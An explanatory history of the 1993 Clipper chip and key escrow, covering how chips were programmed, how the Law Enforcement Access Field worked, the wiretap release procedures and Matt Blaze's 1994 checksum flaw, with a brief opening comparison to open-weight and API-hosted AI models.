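# The Clipper Chip and Key Escrow, Compared with Hosted Access to AI Models

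## What the government proposed in 1993, and why

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones, designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The Clinton administration announced it on 16 April 1993 and invited manufacturers to build it into their products. An eavesdropper on a call between two Clipper phones would hear only noise. But the government would hold a copy of each chip's unique secret number, which police with a court order could use to decode the call. This is key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a decryption key, or the means to rebuild it, for authorised release. The scheme was voluntary, and most companies and most of the public declined it.

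Clipper now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because key escrow and hosted access to AI models are both meant to allow wide use of a powerful general tool while someone keeps control. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer API-only access, in which customers' programs send requests to the owner's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers but never the weights. In 1993 the government proposed to keep a copy of every key, whereas the owner of a hosted model keeps the model itself.

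### Ciphers, keys and the Data Encryption Standard

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right secret number, the key, can unscramble it. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. An attacker who has the scrambled message and knows the procedure can always try every key until one produces a readable message. How long that takes depends on the key's length, measured in bits (binary digits). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an 80-bit key has 2^80, about 16.8 million times as many.

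For most of the period before Clipper, the main civilian cipher was the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) traces its history. It is the report of an Association for Computing Machinery panel that included an NSA official, a Justice Department prosecutor and a civil-liberties lawyer. The National Bureau of Standards proposed DES in 1975, using an IBM design with changes the NSA had recommended, including a shorter key. Critics immediately questioned whether 56 bits were enough and whether the NSA had hidden a trapdoor in the design. The bureau still made DES a federal standard in 1977, and the cipher held up well. Banks and makers of secure telephones used it, and by March 1994 a trade association had counted 152 DES products from 33 countries. The bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology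 (NIST), reissued the standard on 30 December 1993 as *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993).

The short key would still make DES insecure eventually, and Landau and colleagues thought in 1994 that DES was nearing the end of its useful life. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group for the digital world, reported that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 solely to try DES keys. The machine tested 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. The previous record was 39 days, by tens of thousands of networked computers, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers together tested 240 billion keys a second and cut the time to under 23 hours (EFF, 1999). At the 1998 machine's speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than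 400,000 years, so an 80-bit cipher was a serious offer in 1993.

Two telephones also need to share a key before they can encrypt a call, and their owners may never have met. A method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in the 1970s lets the phones agree on a key over an open line. Both phones know a large prime number p and a base b, which are public. The first phone picks a secret number x and sends b^x mod p, the remainder after dividing b^x by p. The second picks a secret number y and sends b^y mod p. Each phone raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder after dividing by p, so both get b^(xy) mod p. With toy numbers, p = 23, b = 5, x = 6 and y = 15, the phones send 8 and 19 and both end with 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 8 and the 19 has to work backwards to x or y, and no one knows a practical way to do that when p has hundreds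 of digits. The phones use the shared result as the session key, a secret number that encrypts one call, and then discard it.

### Wiretaps and the worry about encryption

American police in 1993 wiretapped under a 1968 law known as Title III. An investigator had to swear that there was probable cause to believe that someone was using a particular line in connection with a serious crime. A senior Justice Department official had to approve the application, and a federal judge had to find, among other things, that ordinary methods had failed, looked unlikely to work or were too dangerous. The order then went to the telephone company, which had to help install the tap. An order lasted at most thirty days unless a judge issued a new one. Thirty-seven states had similar laws. Landau and colleagues count 976 orders for electronic surveillance in 1993, yielding 1.72 million intercepted conversations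 at an average cost of $57,256 an order. A separate foreign intelligence law accounted for slightly over five hundred more orders a year on average.

These are small numbers for a country of that size, but police considered wiretaps very important. The FBI credited its taps with contributing to 7,324 convictions between 1985 and 1991, though Landau and colleagues rightly caution that nobody can know in every case which piece of evidence secured the conviction. Nearly two-thirds of all wiretap orders concerned drugs.

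Encryption could make a lawful wiretap useless. Police could get a court order and have the phone company connect the line, but they would record only noise. In 1993 this was mostly a prediction. According to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), police had met very little encryption up to then because it was expensive and awkward to use. The FBI did report 91 recent court orders that police could not fully carry out, but 59 of those failures came from cellular phones and features such as call forwarding, which made it hard to capture a call at all. Officials feared the arrival of cheap encryption devices that ordinary criminals could use without training.

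The NSA had its own reason to worry about the spread of encryption. It gathers intelligence by sorting through enormous volumes of foreign traffic, most of it unencrypted at the time, and even a mediocre cipher makes the sorting harder if it is widely used. Publishing DES had put a good cipher into products around the world and given a generation of outside codebreakers a cipher to practise on. Landau and colleagues suggest that, in hindsight, the intelligence agencies might have considered publishing it a serious error.

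### AT&T's telephone encryptor

On 10 September 1992, AT&T launched the Telephone Security Device Model 3600, a box slightly larger than a hand-held calculator, at a retail price of $1,195 (AT&T, 1992). It was aimed at businesses worried about industrial espionage. The owner connected the box between a telephone and its handset and pressed a button to secure a call. Both callers needed one. The first version, the TSD-3600D, digitised speech, established a session key by the Diffie–Hellman method and encrypted the call with DES. Each unit then displayed four characters derived from the key, which the callers could read aloud to check that nobody was intercepting the call by running a separate encrypted call with each of them.

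Landau and colleagues call AT&T's device the first mass-market voice encryptor from a major corporation, though secure telephones already existed. In November 1992 Attorney General William Barr recused himself and handed the dealings with AT&T to William Sessions, the director of the FBI. Three months later the FBI briefed the new administration's National Security Council in a document since released with passages blacked out. Sessions (1993), in *Clipper Encryption*, reported that AT&T would have made 10,000 of the DES units by 1 April 1993. At the Justice Department's request, the NSA had meanwhile developed a chip that was far stronger than DES but still let police with legal authority listen in. The proposal was to put that chip into AT&T's device and buy 9,000 units for government use at about $1,000 each. The most likely source of the $9 million was a Justice Department fund of forfeited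 assets. Sessions presented the purchase as good value in itself, since the secure phones that agencies already used cost about twice as much and federal and local drug investigators needed to talk to one another privately.

AT&T agreed. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the purchase as an incentive for the company's cooperation. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the NSA drew up the new system in a hurry after the government learned of AT&T's plans. Landau and colleagues write instead that a federal initiative to pre-empt such a product was already under way. Their panel is probably more reliable on the order of events, because it included the NSA official who coordinated the agency's technical support for key escrow, while Blaze offers his account as a personal recollection. Both accounts agree that AT&T withdrew the DES model,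 recalled the units it had already made, and brought out a Clipper model, the TSD-3600E.

### The announcement and the standard

The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme, run jointly with industry, to make telephone calls more private while "meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement". Each device would have two numerical keys, held by separate bodies, and the government would need both to decode its calls. The Attorney General would buy several thousand devices. The cipher, which the NSA named Skipjack, would stay secret, though outside experts could inspect it and report their findings. Officials stressed that police would gain no new legal power to listen to calls.

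The administration was less definite about encryption other than its own. Asked whether it would restrict stronger products if its approach failed, it answered that it was not proposing an outright ban, but also that it was not saying every American was "entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product". It left the matter to a policy review.

In a directive summarised in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the president told the Attorney General to ask manufacturers of encrypting equipment to install the chip, and barred hiding police access from the public. He also told the Commerce Department to write a purchasing standard for federal agencies within six months. In a release the same day, AT&T (1993) said it was pleased to be the first company to commit publicly to Clipper, and that it would use the chip in all its secure telephone products except those for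 classified government work.

The standard took nearly ten months. NIST published a draft on 30 July 1993 and received comments from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the companies and individuals opposed it. EFF had gathered and forwarded 225 of the responses, so the count reflects organised campaigning as much as general opinion. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, conceded that "the vast majority of comments were negative" but attributed many of them to misunderstanding, or to disbelief that the scheme would remain voluntary. In reply, NIST repeated that the scheme would remain voluntary, and the administration promised not to propose any law limiting encryption.

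On 4 February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the Escrowed Encryption Standard, effective from 11 March. It covered unclassified voice, fax and computer data sent over telephone lines. It made a modest legal change, letting agencies specify escrowed equipment without a formal waiver from the DES standard, which stayed in force. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

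### What each side got

The Clipper phone used a cipher with an 80-bit key, designed by the country's best codemakers, and cost the government no more than a DES version would have. It would work with AT&T's other commercial voice encryptors, and the administration offered a better chance of an export licence. A rival company or foreign spy service tapping the line would find the calls far harder to decrypt than calls encrypted with DES.

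The proposal would let the government keep its ability to understand lawful wiretaps. With each call, the chip would send a data field from which officials could recover the session key, once the two agencies holding the halves of the chip's own key had released them. The government would also keep control of the cipher, Skipjack. NIST argued that Skipjack had to remain secret because anyone who knew it could build devices with the same strength but no escrow, which the government did not want to make possible.

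Whether Clipper was better for the buyer depends on the alternative. Officials compared it with an ordinary telephone, which anyone with access to the line could tap and which police could already tap with a court order. Compared with that, Clipper protected the user against everyone else without giving the government any new access. The TSD-3600D phone used a weaker cipher than Clipper but left no key in anyone else's hands, so a buyer who chose Clipper over it got stronger protection against strangers but gave up secrecy from the government.

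A voluntary scheme could help the police only if people with something to hide chose to use it. Twenty individuals and one industry organisation told NIST that criminals were unlikely to do so. NIST replied that the administration was encouraging widespread use to make strong encryption available and affordable, which did not fully answer the objection. The plan made sense if escrowed phones became so common that a criminal would end up using one by default, and the bulk purchase, the federal standard and the arrangement with AT&T all pushed in that direction. Landau and colleagues conclude that, if success meant preserving the police's ability to decrypt calls, the standard could succeed only by displacing competing secure phones. AT&T had already dropped its DES model, although it went on selling other versions that used proprietary ciphers.

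## How key escrow worked, from the chip factory to the wiretap

For police to be able to decode calls from a Clipper phone, the government had to prepare before anyone bought the phone. VLSI Technology, a semiconductor company, made the first chips. Another contractor, Mykotronx, then programmed each chip with its own serial number and secret keys. Officers from two government agencies attended the programming, and each agency took one of the two pieces needed to rebuild the chip's own key.

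Most of the public detail comes from *Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of the outside experts who reviewed the system, and Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. They wrote partly to reassure potential users. They describe many safeguards but make clear that they are not assessing how well those safeguards would work.

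The system used three main keys, each 80 bits long.

| Key | Where it was | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | In both phones, for the length of one call | That call |
| Unit key | In one chip, and in two pieces at two agencies | The copy of the session key that the chip sent with each call |
| Family key | In every chip, and in the police decoding machine | The outer layer of the data field carrying that copy |

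### Programming the chip

The chips were programmed in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a highly secure type of room used by the US government. An officer from each of the two agencies had to be there, along with a representative of the facility who ran the equipment. If one of them had to leave, everyone left, and the room stayed locked until officers from both agencies reopened it. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour, so chips for the 9,000 phones the government planned to buy would take about 75 hours.

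The two agencies, called escrow agents, were NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. The U.S. Department of Justice (1994) said Attorney General Janet Reno had chosen them because they could protect sensitive information and still respond quickly when investigators encountered encryption on a wiretap.

Before each session, each agency used a PC and a smart card to produce two secret values. A random seed would help generate the chips' keys, and a key number would help encrypt the copies that went into storage. For each value, an officer typed on the keyboard, and the computer combined the characters with the timing of the keystrokes and the time of day. It ran the combination through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length, and a random-number generator on the card used the result to produce the value. The officers sealed the floppy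 disks holding the values in numbered, tamper-evident packages and carried them to the facility.

There they loaded both agencies' seeds into a workstation and typed in some more arbitrary characters. The workstation used these inputs to generate two random numbers for each chip. One became the chip's unit key, and the other became the first of the two key components that the agencies would store. The workstation calculated the second component from those two numbers. Since each agency had supplied a seed, neither could predict the keys alone.

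Two other officials, called Family Key Agents, had each generated one component of the family key before the first session, and the workstation combined the components. Every chip received the same family key. The programming device then wrote the family key, the chip's unit key and its serial number (the unique identifier) onto the chip. It could do this only once, because the chip locked the values as soon as the device had verified them.

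### Splitting the unit key

Each component was as long as the unit key itself. The workstation related them by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ:

unit key = component 1 XOR component 2

With four bits in place of 80, a chip's components and key might look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0110 |
| Component 2 | 1101 |
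| Unit key | 1011 |

The workstation would have drawn 1011 and 0110 at random and XORed them to get 1101. XORing the two components, 0110 and 1101, gives 1011 again.

Suppose a thief steals component 1, which is 0110, but not component 2. The key is 0110 if component 2 is 0000, and 1111 if it is 1001. Each of the sixteen possible values of component 2 gives a different key, and all sixteen are equally likely, so the thief knows no more about the key than before the theft. The same holds for 80 bits, where one component leaves all 2^80 keys possible.

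Cutting the key in two would have been much less secure. Someone with the first 40 bits would have to search only the remaining 40, about 1.1 trillion possibilities. At the speed of EFF's 1998 DES-cracking machine, that search would take under 13 seconds.

Before the components left the room, the workstation also encrypted both with a key made from the two agencies' key numbers, so an officer who secretly copied his own agency's disk could not read the component on it. The workstation wrote four identical disks for each agency. Two officers from each agency carried two disks apiece back to their offices, checked one another's packages for tampering, and put the disks in safes that took two people to open. Each agency stored a backup set separately.

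The weak point was the workstation, which briefly held the whole unit key and both components. Under NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), each component was to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent", wording NIST added after a commenter asked for two independent components. Denning and Smid describe a looser procedure, in which the agencies supplied independent inputs and one computer made the components from them. Because splitting a key protects it only once the original is gone, the officers ran a program to erase key data from the workstation before leaving, and locked its hard disks in the facility's safe.

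NIST conceded that requiring two parties to act together had not been one of the chip's original design criteria, and that administrative controls would have to ensure it. The existing technology allowed only one programming session per chip, so the two agencies could not enter their components in separate sessions. A commenter had pointed out that the second agency to enter its component could read the first agency's and so have both. NIST thought later designs might solve this.

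### Setting up a call

Once programmed, the chip went into a product such as AT&T's encryptor. Two encryptors agreed on a session key by the Diffie–Hellman method, as the DES models had done, but the key now had 80 bits to suit Skipjack. The rest of the device handled this agreement and passed the session key to the Clipper chip. A more advanced chip called Capstone could carry out the key agreement itself and produce digital signatures. The government planned to use it first in a plug-in computer card for secure Defense Department email.

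Skipjack used the session key to turn 64 bits of input into 64 bits of output. It did this in 32 rounds of scrambling, according to the outside experts' first report, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). In the voice chip, Skipjack ran in output feedback mode. The chip started from a 64-bit initialisation vector, which changed from session to session and did not need to be secret. It encrypted this vector under the session key, then kept encrypting each result to produce a long stream of unpredictable bits, which it XORed with the digitised speech.

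The other phone already had the session key and received the initialisation vector at the start of the call, so it could produce the same stream. XORing with the same bits twice restores the original. If four bits of speech are 0011 and the stream is 1010, one phone sends 1001 and the other XORs it with 1010 to get 0011 back. An eavesdropper without the session key could not produce the stream.

So far this is ordinary encryption, and police with a wiretap would be as unable to decrypt the call as any other eavesdropper. The chip gave them a way to decrypt it by sending a second item with the initialisation vector.

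### The Law Enforcement Access Field

The Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, was a block of 128 bits containing three things:

- the 80-bit session key, encrypted under the chip's unit key
- the chip's 32-bit identifier
- a 16-bit checksum, officially the escrow authenticator, which let a chip test whether the LEAF was genuine

The chip encrypted all three together under the family key. Writing E_K(x) for x encrypted under key K, and ‖ for joining strings of bits end to end, the structure was:

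LEAF = E_KF( E_KU(KS) ‖ UID ‖ EA )

Here KF is the family key, KU the unit key, KS the session key, UID the chip's identifier and EA the checksum. NIST accepted a commenter's version of this formula as a general description, but the exact encryption method and the way the checksum was calculated remained secret.

The chip therefore encrypted the session key twice, and police needed both the family key and the unit key to recover it. The chip encrypted its identifier only once, with the family key, because police had to read the identifier before they knew which unit key to request. That encryption still hid the identifier from ordinary eavesdroppers, who could otherwise have used it to track a particular phone from call to call.

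Each phone sent its own LEAF, but both used the same session key, so either phone's unit key was enough to decode both sides of the conversation. NIST required the shared session key after a commenter asked for access to both sides. NIST reasoned that with two different keys, police would have needed a court order for each party or would have heard only half of the call.

The LEAF did not help the callers, so anyone who wanted Skipjack's strength without police access had a reason to leave it out. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid LEAF for the current session key. Unaltered Clipper phones were therefore supposed to be unable to decode calls from a phone altered to send a false LEAF or none at all. AT&T's device also timed out if no valid LEAF arrived. Two people who both altered their equipment could still avoid escrow, but Denning and Smid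 thought this mattered less, because people who did not need to talk to ordinary Clipper phones could already use a different cipher.

The receiving chip had to check each LEAF without the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside. But it did have the session key itself and the initialisation vector. Blaze, experimenting with a card containing a Capstone chip, found that the checksum depended on both. The chip rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key, a LEAF paired with the wrong initialisation vector, and a LEAF with any one of its 128 bits changed. It could therefore check that a LEAF belonged to the current call without reading the part meant for the police, although the 16-bit checksum was too short to stop a determined forger.

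The check also depended on keeping Skipjack, the family key and the LEAF method secret inside the chip, because outsiders who had them could build compatible phones without escrow. Brickell and colleagues said that secrecy also protected the NSA's design methods. They judged that callers would have been just as safe with a published cipher, though many people doubted a cipher they could not examine. To protect these secrets, the chip's makers designed it to resist attempts to take it apart and read its contents. NIST cited estimates that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the design.

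### Asking for the key

A wiretap on a Clipper phone began like any other, with the telephone company sending the suspect's calls over a leased line to a monitoring site. If agents suspected that a call was encrypted, they passed it through a Key Escrow Decrypt Processor, a PC with a special circuit board. The PC would not start without a physical key, and its users could choose only from a short menu of commands.

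Representatives of the two Family Key Agents first had to visit and load the family key into the processor. The processor could then recognise any Clipper call that passed through it, remove the outer layer of encryption from the LEAF in each direction and display the two chip identifiers, all without help from the escrow agencies. It could not decode what the callers said until the agencies released a unit key.

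The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) set the rules for releasing key components. It came out on 4 February 1994, the day the Commerce Department approved the standard, and had separate rules for federal criminal wiretaps, state wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance. In each case, an official had to send a certification to both escrow agencies. It had to identify the organisation running the tap, certify that the organisation had legal authority, and give the source of that authority, such as a court docket number, and the date it expired. It also had to confirm that the calls used escrowed encryption and give the serial numbers of the chip and of the decrypt processor that would decode the calls.

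In a federal criminal case, the investigating agency could certify the request itself. A lawyer from the US Attorney's office supervising the investigation then had to confirm it in writing, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable". The escrow agencies had to release their key components when the certification arrived, so the lawyer's confirmation could come after the release. The Justice Department had announced that a lawyer involved in the investigation would vouch for every wiretap, and the rules did require this. The foreign intelligence rules were similar, with confirmation from a Justice Department lawyer.

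State and local police faced a stricter test at this stage, since the chief prosecutor of the state or locality had to submit the request in person or under his or her own authority. Once the key components were released, the rules for state cases were looser. The Justice Department had to check that federal investigators used the components properly and lost the ability to decrypt on time, but in state cases it could only inquire. Federal officials had to mention the use of escrowed keys in their regular wiretap reports to the courts' administrative office, or to the congressional intelligence committees in foreign intelligence cases. State prosecutors could choose whether to mention it.

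The National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption policy, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, describes the escrow agencies as releasing keys when shown court orders. Under the rules, however, a certification had to identify the order but did not have to include a copy. The agencies could therefore check that a request was complete and record it, but they did not judge whether the wiretap was justified. In a criminal case, the judge who issued the order had already done that. The phone's owner would not know about the request at the time. Under the federal wiretap law, people whose calls police had tapped normally received notice afterwards, or learned of the tap through the courts if it led to charges.

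### Decoding the call

In mid-1994, people still carried the keys by hand. At each agency, two officers opened the safe and took out the disks holding the chip's encrypted component and the key number for that programming session. A program on a PC found the right component and copied it to a separate disk. Two officers from each agency then took their disks to the monitoring site.

There they checked the serial number on the decrypt processor against the one in the certification. If it matched, they loaded the disks and typed in the date on which the authority for the wiretap would expire. The processor then worked through the layers in order:

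1. It combined the two key numbers to rebuild the key that protected the components.
2. It decrypted the two components and XORed them to obtain the chip's unit key.
3. It used the family key to open the LEAF at the start of a call.
4. It used the unit key to decrypt the session key inside the LEAF and checked that the checksum was valid.
5. It used the session key to decode both sides of the conversation.

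A separate device turned the decoded bits back into speech. The officers destroyed the disks holding the components and took the key numbers home.

Steps 3 to 5 needed no further contact with the escrow agencies. Each new call had a new session key, but the processor could recover it with the unit key it already held. Agents could therefore listen almost as the call took place, and could also decode tapes they had made since the start of the wiretap.

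Encrypted calls required a change in ordinary wiretap practice. Investigators are supposed to avoid listening to or recording conversations unrelated to the case, a rule known as minimisation, but they cannot tell what is relevant while a call is still encrypted. The Justice Department's procedures therefore provided that federal criminal wiretap orders would let agents record and keep encrypted calls and sort them later.

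When the surveillance ended, or at the latest when the order expired, an officer issued a command that erased the unit key from the processor. Each escrow agency would then receive an authenticated confirmation. If none came within a set time after the order expired, the agencies were to alert the Justice Department, which would investigate.

### The safeguards and the state of the system in 1994

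The designers tried to prevent anyone from misusing the system alone. The people who programmed chips did not act as escrow officers or police. Escrow officers brought components to a decrypt processor but had no processor of their own. They had no access to the family key, so they could not open a LEAF to see which phone had made a call. The Family Key Agents never held parts of a unit key. Smid, the programme manager, oversaw the whole operation but could reach the stored components only with an escrow officer present.

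So that no one would see a key, computers generated the keys and passed them on by disk without printing or displaying them. Officers logged each time they generated, stored or retrieved key material and each time police requested a key or confirmed that they had erased one. They kept the original logs in safes. Denning and Smid acknowledged that the logs could not prevent misuse but considered them a strong deterrent. The designers and escrow officers all had security clearances. Police who used a decrypt processor might not, so the designers planned its final version for users without them.

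These measures protected fairly well against a single dishonest insider. An escrow officer would have needed help from inside the other agency, and a police officer with a processor would have needed both agencies to accept a false certification. The measures were weaker against someone with a plausible claim to authority, because the agencies had to rely on what officials told them. In such cases, the main protection was the Justice Department's later check. The Department also specified that a breach of its procedures would not be grounds for excluding wiretap evidence that police had otherwise obtained lawfully.

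Much of the system was still unfinished when Denning and Smid wrote. From September 1993 to April 1994, Mykotronx programmed chips and the agencies stored the components, but police had no decrypt processor and the agencies had no working procedure for retrieving a key. An interim system followed in May 1994, with a single prototype processor, the program for copying a component from disk, and the hand deliveries described above.

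The planned final system would have replaced most of the travel and paperwork with encrypted links between the agencies, the programming facility and the police. Computers at each agency would have stored the components, released them electronically and kept the logs. The decrypt processor would have erased the unit key automatically when the wiretap authorization expired, whereas in the interim system an officer had to give the command.

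The final system was also meant to let an agent decode calls within two hours of both escrow agencies receiving a valid certification. Denning and Smid give no time for the interim system, which needed four people to retrieve disks from two sets of safes and travel to the monitoring site. No one could have measured that time on a real case, because the agencies had not yet released any operational key components when Denning and Smid wrote. The agencies were not to release any until the programme had placed its software under formal change control and the Justice Department had given interim approval. The published release procedure therefore describes how officials intended key escrow to work, before they had used it in an investigation.

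### What a released key could open

The session key changed with every call, but the unit key stayed the same for the life of the chip. Anyone with the unit key and the family key could decode any recorded call to or from the chip's phone, provided the recording included the call's LEAF.

Suppose police obtained a thirty-day order in June and the agencies released the unit key of a suspect's phone. The key would decrypt the calls police recorded in June, as well as any call recorded in March or, if someone still had the key, the following year. The law limited which calls police could record and for how long, but the encryption imposed no such limits. If the key leaked, a foreign spy service could also decrypt any old recordings it had of the phone's calls. The suspect could not change the key without replacing the chip.

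This made it more important to erase the key at the end of a wiretap than if the key had decrypted only one call. The rules barred police from keeping the components or using them for anything other than that wiretap. The escrow agencies returned their own copies to the safe, so they could release the same key again under a later order.

An industry organisation raised the problem with NIST during the comment period and argued that a different design could prevent it. For example, the escrow agencies could have kept the unit key and used it on request to decrypt the session keys of particular calls. Police would then have received only the keys to those calls. But they would have had to make a request for each call, and could not have listened to new calls as they happened unless the agencies responded almost instantly. NIST answered that procedures for controlling the use of unit keys were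 outside the scope of the standard. It acknowledged that the first Clipper chip, the MYK-78, had no technical controls of this kind, and said that manufacturers could add them to later designs.

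## Technical flaws in the Clipper design

The best-known flaw in Clipper hindered the police but did not make calls less private. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could keep the strong cipher while making the government's copy of the session key useless. Users faced other risks, from a cipher they could not inspect and from a growing collection of keys in two government offices.

### Why the chip relied on a checksum

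The receiving chip could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), because that required the sending chip's unit key. Decrypting the copy would have been the ideal way to check the LEAF. But the designers could hardly put every unit key in every chip, since anyone who broke into one chip would then have had the keys to every phone.

Blaze notes that the LEAF used only secret-key encryption, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts. Public-key encryption, which uses separate keys for the two operations, might have avoided the problem. Because the encrypting key can be public, a receiver could in principle encrypt the session key again and compare the result with the copy in the LEAF. But public keys are long. The numbers that AT&T's first encryptor used to agree on a session key were 768 bits long, six times the length of the entire LEAF.

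The chip could validate a LEAF only by its 16-bit checksum, which it could test without decrypting the session key inside. A LEAF with the right checksum would therefore pass even if it had a meaningless string in place of the encrypted session key.

Sixteen bits have 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. If a LEAF consists of random bits, the chance that its checksum happens to be right is 1 in 65,536. The chance that at least one of n random LEAFs passes is

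1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^n

The chance of finding a random LEAF that the chip accepts reaches one half after about 45,000 tries and 99% after about 302,000. The average is 65,536 tries, which is a small number for a computer.

### What Blaze found

The NSA gave Blaze access to the hardware. When a group from the agency briefed Bell Labs on key escrow, he and his colleague Steve Bellovin asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the group agreed. A week after the summary appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a card that contained the Capstone chip and was intended for encrypting email. The agency also agreed to let him publish his results.

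The card was much easier to experiment with than AT&T's phone. Blaze would have had to take out the phone's Clipper chip and work out what each pin did, whereas the card plugged into a computer and his programs could send commands to the chip directly. Many public objections to Clipper were political or depended on secret information. Blaze chose to study how the chips made people send the LEAF, a question he could settle with the card.

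He circulated his answer in a paper in April 1994. A user could obtain a false LEAF that an ordinary chip would accept but that was useless to the police. The user could then exchange messages encrypted at Skipjack's full strength with people whose equipment was unaltered.

The police would probably have noticed a false LEAF, because their decrypt processor would have displayed a random 32-bit identifier. With 9,000 chips in service, the chance that the identifier belonged to a real chip would have been about 1 in 477,000. Even then, the police would have had no unit key to ask for.

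If only one person on a telephone call sent a false LEAF, the police could have used the other phone's genuine LEAF, which held the same session key, to decrypt the call. Both callers would have needed altered equipment to prevent this. An email carries only the sender's LEAF, so a single false one was enough to prevent decryption.

Two published estimates of the time needed to find a false LEAF differ, but both are under an hour. The draft of 20 May 1994, which NIST answered, gave 28 minutes. In September, Denning and Smid gave about 42 minutes for the 65,536 tries needed on average. These figures imply about 39 and 26 tries a second, so the difference may come from different measurements of the card's speed.

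### What a longer checksum would have changed

A technical fact sheet from NIST (1994) explained why the checksum was so short. The encrypted session key took up 80 bits of the LEAF. The designers first allowed 25 bits for the chip's identifier, enough for about 33.5 million chips, but raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could number their chips without duplicates.

Industry representatives had initially opposed any checksum because data sent over telephone and radio links sometimes arrives with errors. With a checksum, one wrong bit in the LEAF could stop a call from going through. They eventually accepted a checksum if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits, which left 16 bits for the checksum.

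Blaze suggested a longer checksum. Each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, so at the speeds implied by the two estimates the times would have been:

| Checksum | Chance that a random LEAF passes | Average time, from the 28-minute estimate | Average time, from the 42-minute estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 28 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | 5 days | 7.5 days |
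| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 3.5 years | 5.2 years |

With a 32-bit checksum, a user with one card would have needed 3.5 years to find a LEAF that worked with only one session key. Using a thousand cards could have cut that to about 31 hours, but hardly anyone would go to that trouble for one message.

The LEAF would have had to be 144 bits long instead of 128. AT&T's phone sent speech at 4,800 bits a second, so the extra 16 bits would have added about three thousandths of a second. On a line that corrupted one bit in 10,000, they would have raised the chance of a damaged LEAF from about 1.3% to about 1.4%. The engineers had a reasonable objection to checking the LEAF at all, but once they had accepted the check, the 128-bit limit brought little benefit. It did suit a cipher that worked on 64 bits at a time, though NIST did not give that as a reason.

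### The official reply

The government first responded on 2 June 1994 with NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which took much of its case from Blaze's own draft. Blaze had written that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic, and NIST correctly emphasised that the chips protected their users as well as before.

NIST also argued that live calls were impractical targets, and Blaze agreed that nobody would wait 28 minutes for a call to start. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone, besides timing out, had no external connection through which a user could test LEAFs. The argument holds for telephones but not for Tessera, an email card, because email can easily wait half an hour.

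AT&T used this difference to defend the product it was selling. In CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), a company spokesman said the finding concerned only "proposed future extensions" and not the government standard, which covered voice, fax and low-speed data. He was right about the standard, but the government planned to use Capstone for Defense Department email, so the flaw affected the next stage of the programme. The spokesman also said the Clipper chip had not gone through the same kind of testing, which left open the possibility that it had flaws too.

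According to NIST, the NSA had already addressed the email problem by building additional safeguards into the production version of the Tessera card. Denning and Smid gave the example of a counter that could pause the card or lock it after too many faulty LEAFs. A one-minute pause after each failure would raise the average time to find a false LEAF from under an hour to about 45 days. A card that locked permanently after 100 failures would give its owner only about a 1 in 655 chance of finding one. This was the most convincing part of the reply, because it fixed the weakness without lengthening the LEAF. However, a strict limit could have locked out honest users on a bad line.

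The reply was less convincing about people who wanted to evade the police. NIST said they would most likely choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption on top of Clipper. That was probably true, but both methods required the other person to have matching equipment. A user with a false LEAF could communicate secretly with anyone who had an ordinary escrowed device, which the designers had added the checksum to prevent. NIST's argument also undermined the case for the whole scheme, because if serious criminals had easier ways to avoid escrow, even an unbreakable checksum would not have helped the police to hear them.

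Finally, NIST said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the police access. NIST added in its fact sheet that the designers had understood attacks like Blaze's from the start and judged 16 bits adequate for the first intended application, the telephone. That judgement was defensible, because the delay protected live calls. It is less clear why the NSA gave Blaze a prototype email card with the same short checksum and apparently nothing to make up for the missing delay. An unnamed NSA source told CyberWire Dispatch that Blaze's paper was "a major embarrassment for the program" and that the flaw would be fixed. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it is more consistent with the prototype's design than the official account is.

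### The secret cipher

The government kept Skipjack and the method of making a LEAF secret because outsiders who knew them could have built compatible chips without escrow, even if the checksum had been perfect. Users therefore had to trust a secret cipher designed by the NSA, whose job includes breaking ciphers.

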